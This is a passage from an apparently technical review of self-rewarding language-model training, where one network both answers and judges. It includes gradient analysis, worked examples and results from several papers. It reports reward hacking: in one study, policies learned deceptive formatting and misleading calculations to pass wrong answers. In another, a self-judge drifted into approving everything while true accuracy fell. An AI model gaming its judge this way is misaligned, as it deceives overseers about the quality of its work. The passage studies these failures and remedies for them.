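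A model can compute a reward from its own probabilities, such as the log-likelihood $\log \pi_\theta(y)$. The judge term is then the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$, which is zero. The same holds for DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, because the reference model is fixed. With either reward, stopping the gradient does not change the average update, but every update that makes a response more likely also raises its reward.

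Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, make the stop-gradient argument for models that both generate and interpret images. Their judge is the network itself, asked whether an image matches its prompt, and the reward is the strength of its "Yes" response. Even with the reward gradient stopped, updating the generator changes the shared weights and therefore the judge.

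Chen and Pan also distinguish a change in the judge's scores from a loss of its ability to rank images. Any shared update can change the scores, and a uniform rise leaves the rankings the same. They therefore measure how often the judge still scores a good image above a bad one, using pairs they chose before training.

*Soft-SVeRL* is less careful about this distinction. It argues that ordinary policy optimisation does not favour better answers over a more permissive judge, because both raise the objective. That is true of the objective $J$, but the researchers train the generator with GRPO on yes-or-no verdicts, and this update follows only the policy term. Since that term does not directly favour permissiveness, the over-approval they observed without safeguards is better explained as a side effect of the policy's updates.

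### In DPO, the coupling waits for the next round

DPO seems to avoid the problem because its loss contains no reward from the judge. Yuan and colleagues also keep the labels fixed throughout each round, so there is no judge term whose gradient would need to be stopped.

The model's ability to judge still changes during the round, but this doesn't affect the labels until the next round. By then the weights have changed over many steps, so multiplying a slope by the total change may be a poor estimate of how the scores have shifted.

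DPO uses only the order of the scores, so a small change in them often has no effect, but it can reverse a label. Suppose the judge gives two responses average grades of 4.33 and 4.00. If a round of training raises both grades by 0.3, the first response still scores higher. If it raises the first by 0.1 and the second by 0.5, the grades become 4.43 and 4.50, and DPO now trains the model to favor the second response over the first.

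When the implicit reward is the judge, a DPO step tends to reinforce the label it trains on. The loss falls as the gap between the two answers' implicit rewards widens in the winner's favor, and the judge picks the winner by that same gap, so a sufficiently small gradient step on a single pair cannot narrow it. If the label was wrong, the judge then favors the wrong answer more strongly, though training on other pairs may later correct this.

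DPO and online reinforcement learning differ partly in how much the policy changes before the judge scores new responses. Like DPO, PPO and GRPO score a batch before training on it, so the labels for that batch stay constant even if the judge runs on the current weights.

### A two-answer example

The following constructed example has a single parameter, small enough to work through by hand. A question has a right answer and a wrong answer, $W$. The policy picks $W$ with probability $\sigma(\theta)$, and $\theta$ starts at 0, so it initially picks each answer half the time. The judge gives the right answer a score of 0.5 and gives $W$ a score of $\sigma(b + \theta)$. The constant $b$ determines whether the judge starts out too generous to $W$. The average reward is

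$$J(\theta) = 0.5 + \sigma(\theta)\big[\sigma(b+\theta) - 0.5\big]$$

The policy picks $W$ with probability $p = \sigma(\theta)$, and the judge gives $W$ a score of $s = \sigma(b+\theta)$. The policy term of the gradient is $p(1-p)(s - 0.5)$, and the judge term is $p\,s(1-s)$. The learning rate is 10, so each step adds ten times the gradient to $\theta$.

With $b = 0.2$, the judge initially scores $W$ at 0.550, which is 0.050 too high. If the code stops the gradient through the judge, only the policy term remains. It equals $0.25 \times 0.050 \approx 0.0125$, and the first step moves $\theta$ from 0 to about 0.125. The same change raises the judge's score for $W$ to 0.580, so its error in favour of $W$ grows to 0.080. The slope formula predicts this increase well, since the slope of the score is 0.248 and $0.248 \times 0.125 \approx 0.031$.

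The larger error produces a larger second step, which brings $\theta$ to about 0.325 and the judge's error to 0.128. The policy now picks $W$ 58% of the time. The average reward from the changing judge has risen from 0.525 to 0.574, while the chance of a right answer has fallen from 50% to 42%.

Freezing the judge at its initial weights stops its error from growing but leaves it at 0.050. The frozen judge still scores $W$ too highly, so the policy moves towards $W$ and picks it 56% of the time after two steps.

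**A correct judge with the full gradient.** With $b = -1$, the judge scores the wrong answer $W$ at 0.269, below the right answer's 0.5. The policy term is $-0.058$, which on its own would make $W$ less likely. But the judge term is $0.5 \times 0.269 \times 0.731 \approx +0.098$. The total is $+0.041$, so the update makes $W$ more likely even though the judge ranked the answers correctly.

The policy picks $W$ 60% of the time after one step and 81% of the time after two. After the second step, the judge scores $W$ at 0.607, higher than it scores the right answer. At the starting point, the judge would have to score $W$ below about 0.19 for the full gradient to move the policy away from $W$.

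In this example, the full objective is highest at the wrong answer for any value of $b$. The policy and the judge share $\theta$, so a large enough value makes the policy pick $W$ almost every time and the judge score it close to 1, whatever the judge's initial opinion. Always giving the right answer scores only 0.5.

**A correct judge with the gradient stopped.** Keeping $b = -1$ but removing the judge term reverses the outcome. The first step moves $\theta$ to $-0.578$, so the policy picks $W$ 36% of the time and the judge's score for $W$ falls to 0.171. After the second step, the policy picks $W$ 21% of the time and the judge's score for it is 0.088. Training has strengthened the judge's correct preference, increasing its margin in favour of the right answer from 0.231 to 0.412.

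With a frozen judge, $W$ would have fallen only to 25% after the same two steps. The average reward under the shared judge falls slightly during the first step, from 0.384 to 0.382, although the policy has improved, because the judge now gives lower scores to the wrong answers that the policy still produces.

With the gradient stopped, the sign of $b + \theta$ therefore determines the direction of training. If it is positive, the judge favours $W$, and both the policy and the judge move further towards $W$. If it is negative, both move away from $W$. The coupling amplifies the judge's initial preference, whether or not it is correct.

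The usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting policy doesn't always contain the growing error. With $b = 0.2$ again, a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.1$, and the gradient through the judge still stopped, training settles with the policy picking $W$ 62% of the time if the judge is frozen and 99% if it is shared. The penalty gets stronger as the policy moves away, but the shared judge's error grows faster at first. The *Soft-SVeRL* runs used no KL penalty, so they don't show how much it would help in a real system.

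### Three schedules for the judge's weights

The example also lets us compare a judge that keeps the policy's initial weights, one that copies the policy's weights at intervals, and one that always uses the current weights. The table shows the state after four steps with the gradient stopped. The periodic judge copies the weights after every second step.

| Judge weights | Judge's error in favour of $W$, $b = 0.2$ | Chance of $W$, $b = 0.2$ | Chance of $W$, $b = -1$ |
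|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0.050 | 62% | 13% |
| Copied every two steps | 0.227 | 69% | 9% |
| Current | 0.283 | 75% | 8% |

The periodic copy gives results between the other two. With $b = 0.2$, its error is 0.050 for the first two steps and 0.110 for the next two, then rises to 0.227 with the copy after step four. Between copies, the policy trains against a fixed target, and the developers can test the new judge before using it. But copying the weights without a test also copies whatever the policy has learned, including its errors, and a longer interval only delays this feedback.

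The same delay means the judge benefits more slowly when its initial lean was right. With $b = -1$, judging with the current weights reduces the wrong answer to 8%, while judging with the initial weights leaves it at 13%. No schedule is best for both values of $b$, and a developer would need some independent evidence about the answers to tell the two cases apart in advance.

Chen and Pan compared several schedules for updating the judge while training an image generator for 2,000 steps. They tested each judge on 300 prompts, each paired with one good and one bad image. Before training, the judge scored the good image higher with a probability of 0.812. That probability fell by 0.18 when the judge used the current weights. It fell by 0.12 when the judge used a moving average of the weights, a gradual version of periodic copying that gives each new set of weights a small share. It fell by 0.056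 when the judge followed the policy for 250 steps and then stayed fixed, and it did not change when the judge was fixed from the start.

The 250-step result suggests that the judge began losing accuracy early, since about a third of the loss in accuracy under the current weights had occurred in the first eighth of training. These results come from one image generator, where the stopped-gradient coupling reduced the judge's accuracy. They do not establish that a language model's judge would lose accuracy at a similar rate, or at all.

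Chen and Pan also tried refreshing the judge after each 2,000-step round. They trained it on new images from the policy, which the judge itself had labelled, and then froze it again. Its best rank correlation with a panel of outside scorers fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. This procedure does more than copy the policy's weights, so it isn't a direct test of the periodic schedule. But it shows that newer training data may not restore a judge's accuracy if the judge still supplies the labels.

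### What the example leaves out

The example assumes the strongest possible link between answering and judging, because one number controls both and raising it always favours $W$ in both roles. In a real network, learning to write better answers might instead help the model recognise bad ones. The slope of the score could then have the opposite sign, and training could correct a judge that starts out wrong.

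It also leaves out other questions. Suppose the same $\theta$ affects a second question, on which the judge scores the right answer at 0.5 and the wrong answer at $\sigma(-0.1 + \theta)$. The wrong answer's score starts at 0.475, so the judge ranks the two correctly. With $b = 0.2$, a single step of training on the first question raises that score to 0.506 and reverses the ranking, although the policy hasn't been trained on the second question. Across thousands of prompts, such side effects could spread errors or cancel them out.

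The effect also depends on the learning rule. The example uses raw scores, so the step grows with the judge's error. GRPO usually divides by the group's spread, which removes the size of the gap when only two scores are possible. A group of eight responses with three $W$s would get the same standardised rewards whether the judge's error was 0.050 or 0.283. With $b = 0.2$, all three schedules would then train the policy identically, even as the shared judge's scores drifted. DPO behaves similarly because it uses only the order of the responses. Under these methods, the coupling changes the policy's training once it changes how the judge ranks responses, or changes the relative gaps in a group with several different scores.

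The calculations also omit sampling noise by using exact averages. Real training estimates these averages from a few responses, so a chance run of $W$s could move $\theta$ far enough to reverse the judge's preference.

Finally, the example shows what freezing the judge prevents but omits the main drawback. The policy in the example only chooses between two answers that the judge has already scored, so the frozen judge's accuracy doesn't change. A real policy can learn to write unfamiliar responses, which a frozen judge may score less accurately.

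## When a judge that learns with the policy gives better labels

A judge that learns alongside the policy could learn to judge the new kinds of answers the policy produces, but its labels help only if they contain information that those answers do not already reflect.

### Judging can be easier than answering

The main reason to expect such information is the *generation-verification gap*, which means that on many tasks, checking an answer takes less skill than finding one. In the puzzle Countdown, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Making 19 from 2, 3, 5 and 7 may take several attempts, but checking that $7 \times 3 - 2 = 19$ takes one line of arithmetic.

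A judge that makes mistakes can still help train a policy. Suppose a policy answers 40% of questions correctly, and its judge approves 80% of the correct answers but also 30% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge approves 32 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the approved answers are correct. Rewarding approved answers tends to make correct answers more likely. If the judge approved correct and wrong answers equally often, its labels would carry no information about which answers were correct.

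Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found such unused information in models they had not trained further. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote 16 solutions to each programming problem, then compared them in pairs without access to test results, scoring both from 1 to 10. On the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, a single solution was correct 40.2% of the time, while the top-ranked solution was correct 63.9% of the time.

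The judgements were less useful when a model scored each solution separately than when it compared solutions in pairs. On one problem, the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct gave full marks to 12 of its 16 solutions, although only four were correct. When it compared the solutions in pairs, it picked a correct one.

The gap can support training even if the judge never changes. Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025), in *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown with a fixed copy of the same model as the judge. The judge saw only the final answer and marked it correct or incorrect. With the most explicit of four judging prompts, performance rose about 20% over the baseline, roughly as much as when a program checked the arithmetic instead.

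With the other three prompts, the policy learned to get wrong answers past the judge with deceptive formatting and misleading calculations, and the judge's reward diverged from the true reward. Simonds and colleagues found that small judges were highly vulnerable to this, while GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, resisted it across a range of prompts.

They also used problems modelled on the MIT Integration Bee, a calculus contest. The self-judged model scored 43% on the contest's qualifying exam, which they report as an 8% improvement. GPT-4o scored 42%, but the exam has only 20 problems, so the one-point difference is weak evidence that the model is better. A stronger 7B model rose from 50% to 67% with GPT-4o as its judge. GPT-4o solved fewer of these problems than the model it was grading, which is good evidence that integrals are easier to judge than to solve.

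In that last run, GPT-4o was an outside anchor, meaning a source of evidence that doesn't depend on the policy's weights. The self-judged runs didn't use correct answers as rewards, but the researchers had refined the Countdown prompt to reduce false approvals, and counting those requires some outside check.

The judge stayed fixed in all of these runs. The self-judged integration score eventually levelled off, and Simonds and colleagues suspect that the fixed judge was the cause, though they did not test this by updating it. Their explanation is plausible because a policy that already avoids every error its judge can detect can learn little more from that judge's labels.

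### What the theory guarantees

In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically for letting the judge change. They claim that repeated rounds of self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model without any outside anchor. Their proof covers one reward, the log-likelihood $\log \pi_t(y \mid x)$ that the model in round $t$ assigns to its own response.

In each round, the model samples two responses per prompt, and a DPO-style loss trains the next model to match the difference between their rewards. The current model serves as the reference. If the training fits perfectly, the update is

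$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)^{\,1 + 1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, each round of self-rewarding squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. If a model gives three answers probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, the top answer rises to 66% after one round and 87% after two, while the second falls to 24% and then 11%. This helps if the top answer is correct, but if the second answer is correct, two rounds cut the model's accuracy from 30% to 11%.

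The theory depends on the starting model through the *policy condition number* $\kappa_0$, the average over prompts of $1/\pi_0(y^* \mid x)$, where $y^*$ is the model's most likely response. If that response always has a probability of 0.5, then $\kappa_0 = 2$. For long responses, $\kappa_0$ can be very large, since a response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 1 in 38,000.

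Fu and colleagues first show that a single round can fail. In the worst case, after one round on $n$ examples, the new model still gives its most likely response a probability of at most one half on some prompts. The share of such prompts is of order $\sqrt{\kappa_0 \log|\Pi| / n}$, where $\Pi$ is the set of models that training could produce. A diffuse starting model has a large $\kappa_0$, so it needs very many examples.

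For $T$ rounds, they prove an upper bound on how often the model remains unsure of its favourite response $y_T^*$:

$$P\big[\pi_T(y_T^* \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{B_T}{\gamma\,\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad B_T = c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}$$

The symbol $\lesssim$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that $\Pi$ contains the best model for the training objective and $\beta$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt{n}$. It also assumes that in every round and for every prompt, the most likely response has probability at least $c$, and its log-probability exceeds that of the second most likely response by at least $\gamma$.

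The term with $\kappa_0$ shrinks exponentially as $T$ grows, but a diffuse starting model still weakens the bound permanently through $c$. Fu and colleagues' conclusion that the starting model's influence disappears is therefore too strong. By their definitions, the minimum $c$ applies to the starting model too, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and the shrinking term is never larger than the permanent term beside it. More rounds can therefore at most halve the bound. With $n = 10{,}000$, $c = 0.01$ and $\kappa_0 = 100$, the largest value allowed, $B_T$ is 20 for one round and 10.9 for three, and it never falls below 10.

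The bound concerns confidence rather than correctness, since $y_T^*$ is the response to which the final model assigns the highest probability. It also doesn't automatically cover prompted judging, as in the method of Yuan and colleagues. A prompted judge can grade an unlikely response above a likely one, so its labels don't follow the update that the theorem describes. Even for rewards based on a model's confidence, the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that some reported gains may come from test material in the model's training data rather than from self-improvement.

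### Updating the judge versus freezing it

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) directly compared an updated judge with a frozen one in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*. They started from majority-vote training, which rewards the answer that most of the model's samples share. Long runs of this training can collapse, as *Co-RL* (2026) also reports. In Li and colleagues' runs, the model converged on wrong answers to hard questions, and reward accuracy fell to about 0.4. To address this, they had the same network check some of the answers before using them as labels.

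For each question, the model samples 64 answers, and the training code measures how many agree with the most common one:

- At 60% agreement or more, the majority answer becomes the label. The model also practises judging on these questions, with the majority answer treated as correct.
- Below 40%, the model checks the five most common answers eight times each. The label is the most common answer that passes more than half of its checks, and if none passes, the code skips the question.
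- In between, the majority answer becomes the label without a check.

This division follows from a measurement of the generation-verification gap. On questions with little agreement, checking improved label accuracy by more than five points at its peak. The improvement was close to zero on the other questions.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 mathematics problems without their answers, then repeated the training with the judge frozen in its starting state. The updated judge led to better results on all five benchmarks in the comparison. They give exact figures for AIME25, a set of 30 competition problems, where the updated judge nearly doubled the accuracy of single answers:

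| Training | Accuracy of a single answer | Chance that at least one of 16 is correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Majority vote alone | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Votes and checks, frozen judge | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Votes and checks, updated judge | 18.2% | 47.0% |
| GRPO with correct answers | 22.5% | 42.5% |

Judging also improved. The frozen judge's error rate rose above 0.35 during training, while the updated judge's fell to a level Li and colleagues call negligible. They also report a false-positive ratio of about 0.6 for their method, which must be a different measure, so it is hard to tell how much judging improved.

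This is the most direct evidence here for a changing judge. Training used no outside anchor, since the judge learned from the model's agreement with itself on easy questions. But the difference of 8.4 points on AIME25 amounts to about two and a half problems. Without the method's bonus for correct answers of unusual length, adding the judge raised the AIME25 score from 8.5% to 13.5% but lowered the score on AMC, another set of competition problems, from 47.1% to 45.4%. The comparison also lacks a separate judge refitted to the policy's new answers, so it supports updating the judge but doesn't show that the judge should share the policy's weights.

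### Using exact answers to train both skills

If the correct answers are known, they can be used to train the judge too. *SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) starts with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program compares each of the policy's answers with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Most methods then discard the answers. SPARK uses them to train the same network to say whether an answer is correct, pick the better of two, or repair a wrong one. The rewards show which judgements are right, so the method needs no human preference labels.

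Liu and colleagues measured how well models answer questions on mathematics benchmarks and how well they judge responses on separate tests where the winning response is known. The table gives average scores for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads text and images, and Qwen2.5-7B, which reads only text.

| Training | Answering, text and images | Judging, text and images | Answering, text only | Judging, text only |
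|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1 | 42.0 | 51.2 | 45.3 |
| Answering only | 55.2 | 50.0 | 51.8 | 44.4 |
| SPARK | 58.8 | 54.1 | 56.6 | 57.3 |

In the text-only model, training on answers alone slightly lowered the judging score, so a model that gets better at answering doesn't always get better at judging. SPARK raised that score by 12 points. The exercises were all math, but the judging tests also covered other subjects.

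The answering scores overstate SPARK's lead because its models also check and revise their answers at test time. When Liu and colleagues let the image model trained only on answering check and revise its answers too, its score rose from 55.2 to 56.6, which reduces SPARK's lead to 2.2 points. The untrained model's score fell from 49.1 to 39.9 under the same procedure, mainly because it often misjudged its own answers.

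SPARK is also weak evidence for self-labelling. Liu and colleagues describe a loop in which better judging improves the policy's training signal, but in their procedure that signal always comes from the exact answers, so learning to judge can affect the policy's answers only through the shared weights. *LaSeR* (2025) trains a similar skill with less computation. It teaches the model to score a response through the probability of one chosen token at the end, using exact-answer rewards as the target, and can then use these scores in the policy's training.

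Singh and colleagues apply joint training to programming, with test cases as an external check. Their model writes several solutions to a problem, then reads them in pairs and gives each a score between 0 and 1. A correct solution should get 1 and a wrong one 0. A score within 0.2 of the right value earns 1 minus its error, any other score earns 0, and the judge's reward is the average over the pair. If it gives a correct solution 0.9 and a wrong one 0.5, it earns $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9 + 0) = 0.45$. Without the cut-off, the judge could guarantee a reward of 0.5 by giving every solution 0.5, which wouldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones.

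As a second safeguard, Singh and colleagues train the judge only on pairs with at least one correct solution, so a model that writes only empty programs earns no judging reward. If the judge could earn rewards on pairs of wrong solutions, the network could do well by writing blank or obviously broken programs, which are easy to score as 0. The judging reward applies only to the judge's output, so this incentive presumably affects the programs through the shared weights.

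They compared the joint model with one trained only to write solutions. During training, the solution-only model wrote eight solutions per problem, while the joint model wrote four and made four judgements, so both learned from the same number of outputs. The joint model's single solutions were correct more often, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests, another programming benchmark.

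The improvement in judging is harder to isolate. When both models also used pairwise comparisons to pick their best solution, the joint model led by 3.6 points on one version of LiveCodeBench. Better solutions therefore seem to explain most of the lead, and better judging adds perhaps one point.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the judge needs current examples. One judge learned from solutions the starting model had written before training, and the other from the policy's latest solutions. The latest solutions gave better results on all three benchmarks. Both judges kept learning, so the difference comes from the examples rather than from freezing the judge. As in SPARK, an exact check supplied the policy's reward throughout.

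### When few answers are known

For many scientific questions, no program can check a full solution. In *Sci-CoE*, He, Feng and colleagues (2026) train one model to write both solutions and procedures for checking them, such as testing the units or working backwards from the result. A much larger outside model, Qwen3-235B, applies each procedure to each solution and returns a pass or a fail. The outside model stays fixed while the model that writes the procedures keeps learning.

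Training starts with 4,000 questions whose answers are known. A checking procedure gets a reward equal to the share of wrong solutions it rejects, but the reward becomes negative if it also rejects any correct solution. For example, a procedure that rejects three of six wrong solutions gets 0.5, or $-0.5$ if it also rejects a correct one.

The next stage uses up to 30,000 questions without answers and rewards each solution by the share of procedures it passes. The model could raise its reward by writing trivial format checks that every solution passes. He and colleagues therefore also reward procedures that differ from one another, but not too much from the typical one.

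Training raised Qwen3-8B's score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of 198 hard science questions, from 61.6% to 65.7%, a gain of eight questions. Its score on the broader MMLU-Pro rose from 63.2% to 64.3%. Scores on three separate tests of judging rose by 0.6 to 1.0 points. The score on a physics benchmark also rose, from 31.8% to 33.1%, but the outside model that graded those answers had also supplied verdicts during training.

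Both outside anchors seem to matter. When He and colleagues skipped the stage with known answers, the GPQA score fell to 58.1%, below the starting model's. When they included that stage but still left out the rewards for variety, the score was 63.1%.

In another test, the policy, rather than the outside model, applied the checking procedures. Its GPQA score was 59.6%, compared with 64.1% for the full method on the same amount of data. The score was also lower, at 58.1%, when the outside model judged solutions without any written procedures. These differences amount to only a few questions, and scores on the other two benchmarks fell only slightly below where they started.

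The judge trained by Li and colleagues needed no known answers or outside model, but it worked on mathematics problems, where a program can match final answers and count the votes.

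## How shared weights lead to over-approval

On tasks without exact answers, a policy that grades its own work can become steadily more lenient. *Soft-SVeRL*, a study from the AI company Cohere, documents this using instructions that a program can check. The researchers kept the program's verdicts out of the training and compared them with the model's grades of its own work.

### A judge that answers Yes to everything

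The training set has 56,339 prompts with explicit requirements, such as a length limit or a banned word. Before training, an outside model, DeepSeek-R1, turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions, usually five to eight. The policy, an adapted version of Cohere's small model Command R7B, writes eight responses to each prompt, and the same network then answers every question about every response. A response gets the full reward if it passes the whole checklist and partial credit if it passes some of it.

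Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 73.9% on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts whose requirements a program can verify. After 400 steps of grading itself without safeguards, it scored 55.1%, although the reward it gave itself had gone up. The researchers call this *always-yes collapse*. When grading, the model answers Yes to nearly every question, whether or not the response meets the requirement.

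Most of the drop presumably came before the judge approved everything, when it still rejected some responses but its rejections no longer followed the instructions. Approving everything can't explain the drop by itself, because GRPO has no difference to learn from when all eight responses to a prompt get the same reward. With no KL penalty in these runs, the policy would then stay roughly where it was.

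The researchers name two causes. One, which they call "correlated priors", is that the network's errors in writing and judging are correlated. Suppose a prompt asks for three bullet points about Paris without the word "travel". If the network uses the word because it has lost track of the rule, it may well miss the violation when it checks the response. A judge can therefore do well on a general test of judging but badly on the responses it scores in training, because those come from a network that tends to make the same mistakes.

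The other cause is the gradient coupling described earlier: with shared weights, the reward can also rise because the judge becomes more lenient.

Another run in the study helps separate the causes. Its judge was a frozen copy of the starting policy, so its errors were still correlated with the policy's, but it couldn't become more lenient. The run scored 73.83% after 200 steps, almost exactly where it began. This suggests that correlated errors alone stopped the policy from learning, and that letting the judge change made the policy get worse. The comparison is loose because the run that collapsed was twice as long.

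### Repairing the judge during training

The repair has three parts. The simplest is to ask each checklist question eight times and pass the requirement if at least six answers (75%) are Yes. This works well against random mistakes. If the judge approves a violated requirement 20% of the time, the requirement passes only about once in 800 cases. But voting makes consistent errors more likely to pass. If the judge approves the violation 90% of the time, voting raises the chance of passing to 96%.

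The second part trains the network as a judge. Some of the training examples consist of a prompt, a response, one requirement and a known verdict, and the network earns a reward for giving that verdict. Others are replayed from the policy's recent responses. For these, the code labels a requirement as satisfied if at least 75% of the votes on it were Yes and as violated if at most 37.5% were. It leaves out the cases in between.

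Replayed examples keep the judge's training data close to what the policy currently writes. But their labels come from the judge's own votes, so if the judge consistently misjudges a requirement, replay trains it to repeat the error. The labelled examples are the only independent check on its judgments.

The last part is a penalty on approvals. The researchers motivate it with the optimal policy from the derivation of DPO, whose probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\, e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the checklist reward. Take a response $y^+$ known to be good, and ask how the judge's parameters should change to make $y^+$ more probable under that policy. The gradient is

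$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\nabla R(y^+) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}\big[\nabla R(y')\big]\Big)$$

where $y'$ stands for the policy's own responses. The judge should raise the score of the good response and lower the scores of whatever the policy typically produces. Raising all scores equally achieves nothing, because the two terms cancel.

Applying the subtracted term to every response would also penalize good ones, so the code applies it only to responses that failed at least one requirement. For those responses, the term makes Yes less likely on every requirement that received at least one Yes vote. A response that fails one of six requirements may still deserve its approvals on the other five, but the term makes those less likely too.

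The full objective adds the parts together:

$$J = J_{\mathrm{gen}} + \lambda_v J_{\mathrm{ver}} - \lambda_p J_{\mathrm{part}}$$

Here $J_{\mathrm{gen}}$ is the reward for responses, $J_{\mathrm{ver}}$ the reward for correct verdicts on the judging examples, and $J_{\mathrm{part}}$ the rate of Yes votes on the selected items. The weights $\lambda_v$ and $\lambda_p$ set how much the last two count.

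With labelled examples, three votes per question and a penalty weight of 0.5, the model scored 74.77% on IFEval after 100 steps. Lowering the penalty weight to 0.1 raised the score to 75.56%, which fits the worry about deserved approvals. Adding replayed examples raised it to 76.27%, and using eight votes instead of three raised it to 77.02%.

Each of these gains is about four prompts out of 541, so the order of the variants is less certain than the overall improvement of three points. Besides reducing noise, the last step, from three votes to eight, made it easier for requirements the judge usually approves to pass. With three votes, a 75% threshold requires all three to be Yes, so a requirement that the judge rightly approves 90% of the time passes only 73% of the time. With eight votes, it passes 96% of the time.

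The table puts these runs beside those with other judges. All started from 73.89%.

| Judge | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy, no safeguards | | | 55.1% | |
| Current policy, full repair | 77.02% | | | |
| Frozen starting policy | | 73.83% | | |
| GPT-OSS-20B | | 82.41% | | 84.20% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | | 84.00% | | 85.00% |
| Rule-based program | | 87.20% | | 88.92% |

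The repaired runs stopped at step 100, while the collapse was measured at step 400, so they show only that a shared judge can help early in training. They don't show that the repair prevents the collapse for as long as the external judges kept improving the policy. The difference between 85.00 and 77.02 also doesn't measure the loss caused by self-labelling, because one run had five times as many steps as the other.

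The external judges made many errors. GPT-OSS-20B approved 28% of the requirements that the starting policy's responses violated, yet training with it raised the score by more than ten points.

The repaired self-judge also used checklists from DeepSeek-R1 and labelled examples with known verdicts, which readers might not expect from the name "self-verified". The checklists matter a good deal. When the starting policy wrote them, training with GPT-OSS-20B as judge reached only 75.07% at step 200.

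### Do models overrate their own answers?

If a network makes the same mistakes in writing and in judging, the overlap should also be visible outside training. Most of the evidence concerns *self-preference bias*, a judge's tendency to pick its own response over another model's. Counting how often a model picks its own response isn't enough to show bias, because that response may be the better one.

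*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three other models to correct for response quality. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own responses to those of a similarly sized Llama model 52.3% of the time, while the three other models preferred Qwen's responses 54.5% of the time, so if anything it underrated itself. The 52.3% alone would have suggested a slight bias in its own favor. In a separate comparison across sizes, the 0.5B version of Qwen2.5 overrated itself by 41.7 percentage points and the 14B version by 2.1.

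Bias was much stronger in models of 7B parameters or fewer, roughly the size of the model in the Cohere study. Differences of two points mean little here because human annotators agreed with 74 of the 100 outside verdicts that the researchers checked.

On questions with known answers, researchers can check a model's choices without a panel. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) looked at pairs in which exactly one response was correct. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, when Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer, it was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time.

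These figures are compatible. Suppose the model's own answer is correct in 96 of 100 such pairs, and the model picks it each time. If the model also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four pairs, it wrongly favours itself about 3.4 times, but about 97% of its choices in its own favour are still correct. A strong model looks like a fair judge on average because its answers are seldom wrong, but it judges poorly on the few answers where a correction would help most. Long reasoning before the verdict reduced these errors.

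Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, doubted that such errors have much to do with the response being the judge's own. A model that fails a question may be unable to judge any answer to it. They therefore replaced the judge's own inferior response with an equally inferior one from another model and had the judge repeat the comparison. On AlpacaEval, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior responses a 37.6% chance of being better, only 4.9 points more than it gave the substitutes.

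In a replication of four earlier experiments, half of the reported biases lost statistical significance. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty, but its abstract uses the same figure for a different quantity, so the exact share is unclear. Some bias remained in several larger models. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which studied medical answers, also found that every judge in a panel of newer models ranked its own answer higher than the rest of the panel did.

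Why the judge makes an error matters less for self-labelling than for benchmarks. Every response in a training group comes from the policy, so an equal bonus for the model's own work would leave their order unchanged. The harm comes from approving particular wrong answers. A judge that accepts a false solution because it can't solve the problem mislabels it just as badly as one that accepts it because it favours its own style.

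The control experiment matters for choosing a remedy, because if the judge's errors come mainly from a lack of knowledge, another model of the same ability may be no better and may even make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and also for more accurate models.

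A panel of judges has the same weakness. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Under the usual formula for $n$ equally correlated votes, $n / (1 + (n-1)\rho)$, those ten are equivalent to $10/2.89 \approx 3.5$ independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above $1/0.21 \approx 4.8$. A separate judge is less independent than its separate weights suggest, though it still has the advantage that the policy's updates don't alter it.

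### Shared weights with correct labels

Sharing weights may also harm the policy's answers even when the labels are right. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, tested this with programs, which unit tests can check. They adapted SPARK, which reuses a policy's checked answers to train it to judge and repair answers.

The researchers froze their model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct, and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of added weights with about 1% as many parameters as the model. In one condition, they used GRPO to train the adapter to write programs, with rewards from unit tests. In the other, they followed each round of GRPO with supervised training of the same adapter on two more tasks: picking the better of two programs and repairing a failed one. Both conditions used 311 problems from MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises. The researchers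 tested on 100 other MBPP problems and the 164 problems of HumanEval, a separate benchmark.

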